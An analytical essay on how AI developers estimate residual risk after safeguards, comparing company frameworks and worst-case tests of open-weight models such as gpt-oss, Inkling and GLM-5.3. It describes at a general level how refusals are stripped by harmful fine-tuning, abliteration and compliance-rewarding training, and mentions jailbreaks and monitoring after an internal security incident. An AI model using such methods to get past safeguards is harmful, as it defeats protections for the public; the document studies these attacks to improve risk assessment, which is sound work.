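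The second document, a Safeguards Report, lists the ways a severe harm could occur and matches each to the safeguards that should prevent it. It also gives evidence of how well each safeguard works, assesses the residual risk, and states any notable limitations. OpenAI suggests several kinds of evidence, such as how often red teams succeed with a given amount of resources, how long the company takes to patch a new jailbreak, and how easily testers can open multiple accounts without being caught. These are much better measures than a refusal rate because they show how much effort an attacker needs and how quickly the developer responds.

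But they are only examples, and OpenAI sets no general pass mark for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, judged that the new version reflects clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together. It also criticized the sections on safeguards for mostly leaving out how sure OpenAI has to be, which makes the document a weak commitment. That criticism seems fair, because OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean almost anything without a number or a standard of proof.

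The 2025 framework ties each estimate to the conditions of release. If OpenAI starts to let customers fine-tune a model, or publishes its weights, and the existing reports no longer reasonably apply as a result, the model has to go through the process again. This is an important point in favour of the view, because a residual-risk figure for a hosted model does not measure the risk of the same model as a download, and the rule would stop OpenAI from reusing the figure.

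### Estimates that expire

If residual risk is estimated as of a particular date, the developer needs a way to notice when the estimate no longer holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this most clearly. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices, still based on the Preparedness Framework, fit new laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it records a justification, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". One such condition might be a public jailbreak that reliably defeats the model's filters. Luttenton, Samp and Stone give companies in general much the same advice.

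OpenAI also leaves a safety margin between the estimated risk and the most it would accept, in case the estimate is wrong. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It gives no comparable example for safeguards, such as assuming that a filter is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest. The argument for a margin is at least as strong there because, unlike a model's abilities, a filter's effectiveness may decline because people are trying to reduce it.

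Similar ideas appear in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, is a template for developers based mostly on the Code's safety chapter, though METR cautions that it may not match the Code in every respect. The imaginary developer in the template sets its safety margins according to how uncertain it is. It repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if there is a material change in the model or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept the risk. The belief that users cannot get past a filter would be one of those assumptions, so a good enough jailbreak should lead to a new assessment even if the model has not changed.

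METR also quotes the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, under which developers must assess and mitigate these risks continuously throughout a model's life. That life includes later development by the developer or on its behalf. The duty does not obviously extend to a stranger who downloads a model and removes its refusals, so the rule fits hosted models better than published ones.

OpenAI's six-monthly check is a little narrower than METR's. OpenAI considers whether to update its published report on each of its most capable models, but sees no need for an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Under METR's check, a developer may skip the full assessment on similar grounds only if the model's "affordances" have not changed either, and METR counts susceptibility to malicious actors among these. A safeguard can fail while the model's capabilities stay the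 same. OpenAI has other rules that should cover this. It must update the report if it has reason to believe the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, and under the 2025 framework it reviews its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. But someone has to find that evidence first, and scheduled tests of the safeguards would find it more reliably.

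Anthropic dates its risk estimates. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and covers every model that Anthropic had publicly released by then. For each threat, the company analyses "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It also has to describe notable changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones, and how they affected the level of risk.

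Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for the simpler chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Its policy is therefore consistent with the objection that safeguards can be defeated.

### What revision looks like in practice

The view depends on developers being able to repair safeguards as well as re-estimate them. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which remains on its website (Anthropic, 2026), describes how repair should work. It has four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers (programs that label requests and answers as harmful or harmless in real time), slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations in more depth, and a search for jailbreaks that got through. When Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, it retrains the classifiers on it and tests them again. If it cannot patch the weakness at once,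 it can change the model's standing instructions in the meantime. Anthropic can take these steps only while it has custody of the model.

OpenAI made a larger revision in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended automated monitoring to work it had left out. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

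This case is good evidence for the view, although it concerns a model's behaviour inside the company more than malicious customers. OpenAI found that its controls did not match the risk, and it could act on this finding because it still controlled the model.

The case is less reassuring about who sets the standard. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be at that level. It imposed its strictest controls, let some of Astra's training continue under them, and announced that it would change the framework. This may have satisfied the rule, but outsiders can't easily tell. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The third major version dropped a commitment to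 bring the company's own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

A developer can therefore revise both its estimate of the risk and the level it considers acceptable. This is reasonable, because nobody knew in 2023 what the models of 2026 would be like. But if a company raises its estimate and relaxes its standard at about the same time, it will still find the residual risk "acceptable", but under a standard that allows more risk than before.

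### Who does the checking

The comparison with auditing is also weaker than it appears, because an auditor who tests a company's controls works for a different firm. AI developers mostly test their own safeguards and decide whether the results are good enough, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Reviewers have criticised both Google DeepMind and Anthropic for relying on their own assessments. A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the clearer five-step process in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but found that it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency, but says they still depend largely on what the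 company reports about itself.

Anthropic has partly addressed this. It must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. An independent trust that helps govern the company can also request a review in other cases. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their comments. The company is still working towards outside review of its other reports.

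Self-testing can still reveal problems. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its own capability tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions make a model look less capable than it is, so the company underestimates the inherent risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the problem, but readers have only the company's judgment that the effect was small.

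Even so, a residual-risk figure is still meaningful. A figure from a developer's own tests is weaker evidence than one from an independent tester, so a cautious reader should give it less weight. If nobody has tested a safeguard, the reader should give its claimed risk reduction no weight, as under the PCAOB's rule.

### When the benefits of open release outweigh the risks

Google's own framework contains the hardest case for this view. Google DeepMind can satisfy the framework's security condition by protecting the weights to the recommended level, or by judging that its security is adequate for another reason, such as matching what other developers do for similar models. It can also do so by judging that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". If the deployment condition is also met, Google will deem the model's residual risk acceptable.

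This confuses the size of the residual risk with the reasons for accepting it, which the accounting is supposed to keep separate. Suppose that a hosted model has an inherent risk of 100, in some unit of expected harm, and a residual risk of 5. Google publishes the weights, and the next day someone uploads a copy without refusals. If the benefits of publication are worth 300 in the same unit, publishing may well have been the right decision. But the residual risk is now close to 100. The benefits are a reason to accept that risk, but they don't reduce it.

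The exception also has no upper limit on a model's capability. It covers models that could help with weapons, and even a model that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI. Google otherwise recommends RAND's fourth level of security for the latter, even though this would substantially hinder innovation.

Google can fairly reply that the clause belongs to the fifth step, where the company decides whether to accept a risk, not the fourth, where it estimates the risk. Organisations routinely accept risks in return for benefits, and no risk management standard forbids it. The clause also replaces only the security condition, so Google would still have to find that the deployment mitigations had reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. An honest assessor would give the safeguards little credit once anyone could download the model. The estimate of residual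 risk would then rise towards the inherent level, and Google could go ahead only if it was willing to accept that higher risk, perhaps because equally capable models were already available.

This argument mostly succeeds as a reading of the rules. But it cannot show that Google would write down the higher figure, because considering the defeat of safeguards is optional and the clause does not call for a separate estimate of the risk after publication. The other two companies' policies suggest a fairly easy remedy. OpenAI treats the release of weights as a change that can require new reports. Anthropic states the leftover risk for each threat, then separately explains whether the benefits justify it. If Google did both before an open release, readers would see that it had accepted a risk of about 100 in exchange for the benefits, and could debate that decision on its merits.

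## The view that releasing the weights cancels the safeguards

If anyone can download a model and remove its refusals, those refusals arguably should not count as reducing its risk. A developer that publishes weights would then estimate what the model could do after a capable attacker had altered it, and record that as the residual risk. For the hosted model with an inherent risk of 100, the residual risk would rise from 5 to 100 on the day its weights were published, or above 100 if attackers made the model better at causing harm.

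### What publication takes away

The case for this view rests mostly on the developer's loss of control over the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer that releases the weights can no longer see how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse, or trace a harmful use to its source. It can publish a corrected version, but the correction only works for people who choose to install it, and attackers have no reason to. The developer also cannot take the model back, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button".

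A developer can still revise its risk estimate after publishing weights, but the revision is mostly useful for measuring its mistake. A developer that waits too long can still publish the weights later, although people who would have used them well lose out in the meantime, whereas one that publishes too early cannot correct the error. It therefore seems reasonable to be more pessimistic before publishing weights than before launching a hosted service.

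Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups: ordinary users who do not alter the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Refusals hold back ordinary users only until someone more skilled shares a copy with the refusals removed, as people usually do. An assessor who estimates the risk from each group separately, and gives the refusals full credit against ordinary users, would therefore underestimate the risk from that group.

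Releasing a model's weights may also make models that stay private less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar hosted models, where the provider's monitoring makes such flaws harder to find directly.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Setting the residual risk equal to the risk of the altered model requires someone to build that model and measure its risk. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The models in that study are now far behind the best, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but its method is still useful. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had been testing how often a released model refused unsafe prompts, even though attackers could retrain it.

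They first defined the attacker. This person has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. (Someone who could would have little need of gpt-oss.)

The team began by rewarding the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

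For biology, the team continued training gpt-oss with access to a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. The training data included public and internal biology questions. The model was weakest at debugging laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

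For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on high school, college and uncategorised capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps.

They compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with human experts where they had scores. They also compared it with a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get out of o3 with jailbreaks.

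The biology results show that testing only the released version can mislead. On one of the four internal tests, a set of long written questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts. An assessor who tested only the released version would have recorded the control as perfect. The altered model still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols, even though it was trained on data made for that purpose. It beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse than o3 on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

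In cybersecurity, the altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

OpenAI used these comparisons to justify releasing gpt-oss. It had judged o3 to be below High in both areas, and the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier. They did not retrain the other open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher with retraining. If anything, the comparison therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

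### Worst-case tests in 2026

Thinking Machines, a US developer, ran a similar test on Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters (weights) that it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts the view's central premise, that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. The company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and cyberattack tests on both. The altered models provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

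The refusal scores of the released version would have been little help with this decision. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives StrongREJECT results for Inkling and eight other models. Six of the nine are open-weight, and all nine score between 98% and 99.8%, where higher is safer.

But Thinking Machines describes training its variants only to comply, with no mention of training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did. Its test therefore covers an attacker who wants the abilities the model already has, but may miss one who would train the model further to improve them.

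GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, suggests how much further training can add. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it shares a base with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after pre-training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to figures from the card in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model, and someone who had tested it only with its refusals removed would have missed most of what its base model could support, although few attackers could match Z.ai's resources.

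Meta took a more lenient approach to Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, and so leaves out malicious fine-tuning. Most malicious users probably do lack that expertise, but this offers little protection because one expert can share an altered copy with everyone else.

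Meta released the model because it performed at or below the level of other open-weight models. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, it solved 10, while the three comparison models solved between 7 and 11. Refusals may have affected these scores. Meta noticed that gpt-oss, one of the three, sometimes gave general advice about a challenge without trying to solve it. Meta may well have been right about the risk, but this test could not show whether an unaltered model's low score reflected inability or refusal.

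Meta's newer policy, the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), no longer allows that assumption. Meta now assumes different attackers depending on how it will release the model. For a hosted model, it assumes they can send prompts and use the best available jailbreaks. For an open-weight release, or a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. If Meta might publish the weights, it also does its own training of the model in the dangerous area to estimate the most the model could do.

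This rule could be quite restrictive when combined with Meta's risk thresholds. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, Meta will deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For biological weapons, Meta gives the example of requiring safe responses to at least 80% of the requests in a refusal test, and to at least 40% under typical attacks. Llama 2-Chat 70B refused about 1% of harmful requests after $200 of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning counts as a typical attack on an open-weight model, a dangerous model with ordinary safety training would fall far below the 40% threshold, and Meta could offer it only as a hosted service.

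The result of a worst-case test depends heavily on the attacker its designers assume. OpenAI assumed one with at least a million dollars, while Meta, in its report on Code World Model, assumed one without expertise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the lack of a systematic way to describe attackers as a gap in current testing. Until developers have one, two of them can report worst-case results that assume very different attackers.

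### The safety gap

A worst-case test measures the model with its safeguards removed. The difference between that result and the released version's result shows how much of the apparent safety depends on those safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this difference the safety gap.

Ideally, testers would ask a model realistic, dangerous questions and compare its answers with an expert's. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore multiply two simpler measurements:

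effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark covering hazardous subjects. The compliance rate is how often the model goes along with open-ended harmful requests. The team used a language model to write 1,111 of these requests, 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks.

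The calculation has the same form as the risk managers' formula, with accuracy in place of inherent risk and the compliance rate in place of one minus control effectiveness. The safety gap corresponds to the reduction in risk that a developer credits to its safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap by testing each model, removing its safeguards, and testing it again. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by abliteration. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widened as the models got larger.

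Some invented figures show why this is likely. Suppose that a small model answers 30% of the hazardous questions correctly and a large one answers 80%, and that removing the safeguards raises each model's compliance rate from 5% to 95%.

| | Accuracy | With safeguards | Stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.27 |
| Large model | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

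Both the small and the large model look safe with their safeguards in place. Their safety training is equally good and equally easy to remove, but the large model's refusals blocked access to much more knowledge. A residual-risk figure for the released version therefore becomes more misleading as models improve, even if safety training gets no worse.

The measure is rough. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses every answer and never refuses would score about 0.25. A model can also pick the right option without being able to give someone working instructions. The direction of the finding is more reliable than any particular value, and it fits the results of Hossain and colleagues, who found no sign that safeguards are harder to remove from larger models.

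### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues define an acceptable release in a way that accounts for the removal of safeguards. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote their framework with Z.ai. It adapts a more general framework. Many of that framework's rules assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release.

They argue that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out, so residual risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training. This is slightly too strong, since they also describe filtering the training data as one of the most durable defences available. They want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and consider such tests necessary before an open release. They also recommend treating a model as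 dangerous at a lower level of ability if its weights will be public, because more people will have access to it and nobody will supervise how they use it.

Tse and colleagues weigh this exposure against how well a society can withstand the harm. For instance, a model that is good at hacking is less of a threat where organisations patch their software quickly, and one that can help with biology is less of a threat where companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. This makes sense, but published weights are available in every country at once. Developers would presumably have to base the standard on the least prepared countries, and the framework does not explain how to do this.

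The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights only if the residual risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and potential modifications, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model or giving access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the work can only shift to other organisations under the framework.

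The green-zone condition leads to much the same decisions as assuming that refusals do not reduce risk, but Tse and colleagues do not equate residual risk with the altered model's risk. They say that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, partly because durability tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and that developers should report this uncertainty. If the estimated risk is 5 for the released model and 100 for the altered model, reporting a range of 5 to 100 would be honest but not much help to anyone deciding whether to publish, and applying the green-zone condition means in practice using the upper end.

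### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

The framework offers GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.ai then widened access through its own service. It published the weights on 28 August.

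The concern was well founded. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. That was slightly ahead of two leading hosted models, Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. According to KIberblick, it was behind both at exploiting the vulnerabilities.

In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so this praise is not an independent assessment. According to the article, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights.

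The licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. A licence is also hard to enforce against people who hold the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

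The two weeks mainly gave Z.ai time for more tests and some defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the guardrails as temporary, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. A head start reduces risk because patched software is harder to attack, but it does not limit what a copy with its safeguards removed can do after the release. Tse and colleagues do not state which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in or whether Z.ai's evaluations covered altered copies, so readers cannot tell whether the release met the framework's own condition for publishing weights.

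### Costs and remaining controls

Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models, let alone retrain them. At full precision, Inkling needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors or eight of its newer B300s, and a compressed version needs half as many. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse and colleagues accept that the hardware requirement concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

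This objection is right about running costs. Sharing a stripped copy saves other people from having to strip the model themselves, but each of them still needs hardware to run it. Altering a model does not necessarily take much more hardware than that, since the toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight processors. High running costs make a model less dangerous whether or not it refuses, so they do not count as a safeguard here. They might lower the inherent risk from 100 to 30, and the altered model's risk with it, but they do not justify recording a 5. They will probably also matter less as hardware improves and smaller models catch up.

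Hosting platforms keep some of the control that the developer loses. Many people get models from a few sites such as Hugging Face, which could check users' identities or take down copies whose safeguards have been removed. When a model is expensive to run, people without the hardware have to use a company that runs it for them, and that company can filter and monitor their use. Tse and colleagues consider platforms and the companies that deploy models the main remaining means of control. They also describe ways of marking weights so that investigators can trace altered copies, though a determined person can defeat these methods.

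However, a platform cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded, and people who upload altered versions often drop the original restrictions on use. Hugging Face seems not to have tried very hard to remove stripped models, given how many it hosts. Platform controls may well slow down unskilled users, but under the auditors' rule, an assessor could give them some credit only after somebody has measured the effect.

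Another objection, made in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), is that restricting weights does not fix a more fundamental vulnerability, because fine-tuning also removes safety training from hosted models when the developer sells a fine-tuning service. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 support the claim about hosted models, but the provider keeps the altered copy. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, places the risk of fine-tuning access between the risks of ordinary hosted access and open weights. The objection is a good reason to test hosted models against fine-tuning, as Meta plans to, but it does not show that publishing weights adds no risk.

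### Whose risk the figure measures

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls the safeguards it adds. Suppose an insurer downloads Inkling to answer customers' questions, and it filters requests and answers, monitors accounts, and limits how much each customer can ask. The chatbot would give 200 harmful answers a year without these measures and gives 10 with them. Because the insurer has custody of its copy, customers cannot retrain the model or switch off the filters, and the insurer can repair the filters if they get worse. Its inherent risk of 200 and residual risk of 10 are therefore as meaningful as those for any hosted model.

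But the insurer's safeguards barely reduce the risk to the public from Inkling's release, because someone who wants help with a weapon can run a copy with the safeguards removed. This risk would be the same even if the insurer's filters caught every harmful request.

The insurer's residual risk and the public's are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. Thinking Machines lists among Inkling's "residual risks" that it sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded prompts about harmful topics, and recommends that companies add filters around it. This is useful advice for the insurer, but it doesn't describe the risk that remains for the public. The company's tests of the altered model are much better evidence of that. ISO 31000 naturally leads to the insurer's figure because it focuses on an organisation's objectives, while Guide 51 leads to the public's because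 it focuses on harm.

Safeguards still protect the public against some kinds of harm after the weights are released. Much of the harm from chatbots comes from conversations in which nobody wanted to defeat a safeguard. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had outsiders test how it treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. Most such people will use the model as released or through a company's product, and its safety training still gives them some protection. A residual-risk figure for these harms can reasonably be based on the released model's behaviour, as long as the company offering the product has not accidentally removed the safety training by fine-tuning. For weapons and cyberattacks, where people have a strong reason to find or make a copy without safeguards, the figure should be based on the behaviour of such a copy.

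## The view that inherent risk is the wrong baseline

Some risk managers think nobody should estimate inherent risk. No real organisation operates without controls, so an analyst who estimates the risk "before controls" has to invent a situation, and two analysts may well invent different ones. This objection is not specific to AI, and it would apply even if safeguards could not be removed.

### The objection from risk management

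Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for quantifying security risks, is one of the better-known critics. Slabotsky illustrates Jones's position in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* with clients who wanted to know their inherent risk before they looked at their controls. Their "inherent" figure left out only some of the controls. To leave out all of them, the clients would have had to imagine a workplace that hired people without interviews or background checks and had no locks on its doors. Almost any risk would be high there, so they would learn very little from the rating.

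Jones proposed redefining inherent risk as the current level of risk, with existing controls in place, and residual risk as the risk that remains after the organisation adds further controls. Curtis and Carey found some companies already using the terms this way. The advantage is that the starting figure describes a situation that exists.

The fish wholesaler's cold store shows how an arbitrary starting point can distort the result. The inherent risk without the alarm was £40,000 a year, and an alarm that works nine times in ten cut it to £4,000. Suppose the wholesaler also pays for regular servicing. A stricter analyst leaves that out too, guesses that an unserviced compressor would spoil the £200,000 of stock twice a year, and gets an inherent risk of £400,000. If the analyst then credits only the alarm, the residual risk is £40,000, ten times the first answer. If the analyst also credits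 the servicing, which on the same guess prevents nine failures in ten, the residual risk is £4,000 again.

So the fault in the inherent figure carries over to the residual figure only when an analyst removes one set of controls and adds back a different one. This seems to be common. FAIR Institute's *Take Another Look at Inherent Risk* describes companies that give many scenarios a single inherent rating, rate their controls separately, and then combine the two, even though some controls don't affect some of the scenarios. The claimed reduction in risk is unreliable even when the arithmetic is consistent. Two analysts would both put the wholesaler's residual risk at £4,000, but one would report that controls had cut the risk by 90% and the other by 99%.

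Walter Ehrlich, a South African risk consultant, complains in *Inherent Risk* that a large drop from inherent to residual risk lets executives congratulate themselves, which he suspects is part of the measure's appeal. Ehrlich wrote the paper for IRMSA, the country's institute of risk managers. He draws on a 2023 paper by Carl Gibson, who traces the term "inherent risk" back more than a century and thinks that auditors and risk managers have since changed its meaning. In the ordinary sense of the word, an inherent risk is a permanent part of something. Careful storage affects where and when dynamite explodes, for example, but the risk of explosion remains. Ehrlich would call the level of risk without the main controls "gross risk" instead.

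RISK-ACADEMY's *Never compare inherent to residual risk again* gives another history, in which the idea began with insurers who estimated the maximum possible loss on a property. On this account, insurers moved to more realistic estimates in the 1980s and 1990s, while auditors kept the older idea. Both histories come with little evidence, and the term's origin doesn't determine whether it is useful.

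A more practical criticism is that people can mistake the comparison of inherent and residual risk for evidence that controls work. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* uses the hypothetical example of a council assessing the risk that an official corruptly approves building applications. The assessors guess that the risk would be high without controls and is medium with them, and they conclude that the controls are effective, although they have only compared two guesses. Paladin Risk recommends setting performance measures for each control and checking the results, which is close to the PCAOB's rule that an untested control earns no credit.

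### What defenders use it for

Defenders of inherent risk tend to accept that the estimate is rough. They use it to decide which risks and controls deserve attention, and a rough estimate may be enough for that purpose.

In Protecht's *Inherent Risk*, David Tattam also answers the charge of arbitrariness. He suggests listing the controls first, and defines a control as a specific action the organisation takes to reduce the risk. For a building, security guards and cameras go on the list, but doors and windows do not, because the building would have them anyway. The assessors then estimate the risk with only the listed controls removed, so two analysts with the same list are at least assessing the same situation.

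Tattam uses the result to find key controls, the ones whose failure would leave the organisation with far too much risk. Auditors can then test those controls first, and managers can plan for their failure. Shahrukh (2026), in *Rethinking Inherent Risk*, defends inherent risk in a sense closer to Gibson's. He treats it as a set of underlying characteristics that remain whatever the organisation does, and argues that this explains why some risks need more monitoring than others.

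In Archer's article on whether inherent risk ranking is worth the effort, David Clayton, a risk manager at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, says that a wide gap between the inherent and residual ratings shows that the organisation depends heavily on its controls, so managers need assurance that people are actually operating them. Clayton asks staff to rate the current risk first and work backwards to the inherent risk, because they know the current situation best. Archer is less convinced. He thinks it might be quicker to identify the key controls directly, and he calls it "very heroic" to assume that all controls fail at once.

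Jones later compromised because he thought the no-controls definition was too well established to replace. For a ransomware attack, he suggested setting the probability at 100% and the loss at the whole value of the company, or at the sum of the worst-case losses. The FAIR Institute reports that he also suggested defining inherent risk as the risk that exists "when key controls fail".

Of the starting figures Jones suggests, one based on current risk would hide the risk from removed refusals in AI, while one based on the failure of key controls would show it. Anyone who accepts Jones's criticism and also worries about removable safeguards should therefore prefer the second.

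### How far AI escapes the objection

An analyst can only imagine an office without locks or background checks, but a developer can easily make a model without refusals. OpenAI made one before it released gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines did the same with Inkling. The developer can run the same tests on this model as on the released version, and so observe this part of the baseline instead of guessing.

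Archer's point about simultaneous failure is also weaker for AI. A company is very unlikely to lose its locks, guards and fire service on the same day, but outsiders escape both the filters and the monitoring as soon as they have a model's weights, and they can remove its refusals within hours.

Filtered training data is a partial exception. To find out what a model would know without the filtering, the developer would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which could be extremely expensive. Testers can more cheaply train the existing model on the missing material, but they can't be sure the result is the same.

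The larger difficulty is that a model's abilities are only part of the risk. Protecht breaks the likelihood of fraud into whether a person is dishonest, how skilled they are, and whether they would succeed if they tried. Tattam considers a person's dishonesty virtually impossible to determine, and thinks the inherent likelihood of any deliberate act is unknowable for the same reason. Tests on a model without its safeguards give evidence about the chance of success and how much skill the model can supply, but not about how many people want to release a pathogen or attack a power grid.

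A would-be attacker has to get past laboratories that control their materials, companies that screen DNA orders, and the police. Tattam's method includes all of these in the baseline because none of them is an action by the developer. This is a sensible rule, but it means that a model's inherent risk can change while its weights stay the same. If DNA companies stopped screening orders, a model released two years earlier would become more dangerous.

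Google's inherent risk assessment mostly avoids these problems by measuring only whether a model has reached a critical level of capability. "Capability without safeguards" would be a more accurate name for the result. The definition of that level still contains assumptions about the world. For CBRN weapons, it compares the model's help with a world that has no generative AI. But people can already get help from other models, including open-weight ones with their safeguards removed, and an assessor has to decide whether to count that help.

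### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the main alternative to inherent risk as a way of deciding what to release. In its simplest form,

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release.

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst imagines the world without the model, rather than without the controls as for inherent risk. This is often easier, particularly before release, because the world without the model can still be observed. Safeguard removal remains a problem, however, because the analyst must still decide whether to assess the model with or without its safeguards. For deliberate misuse of an open-weight release, the sensible choice is to assess it without them.

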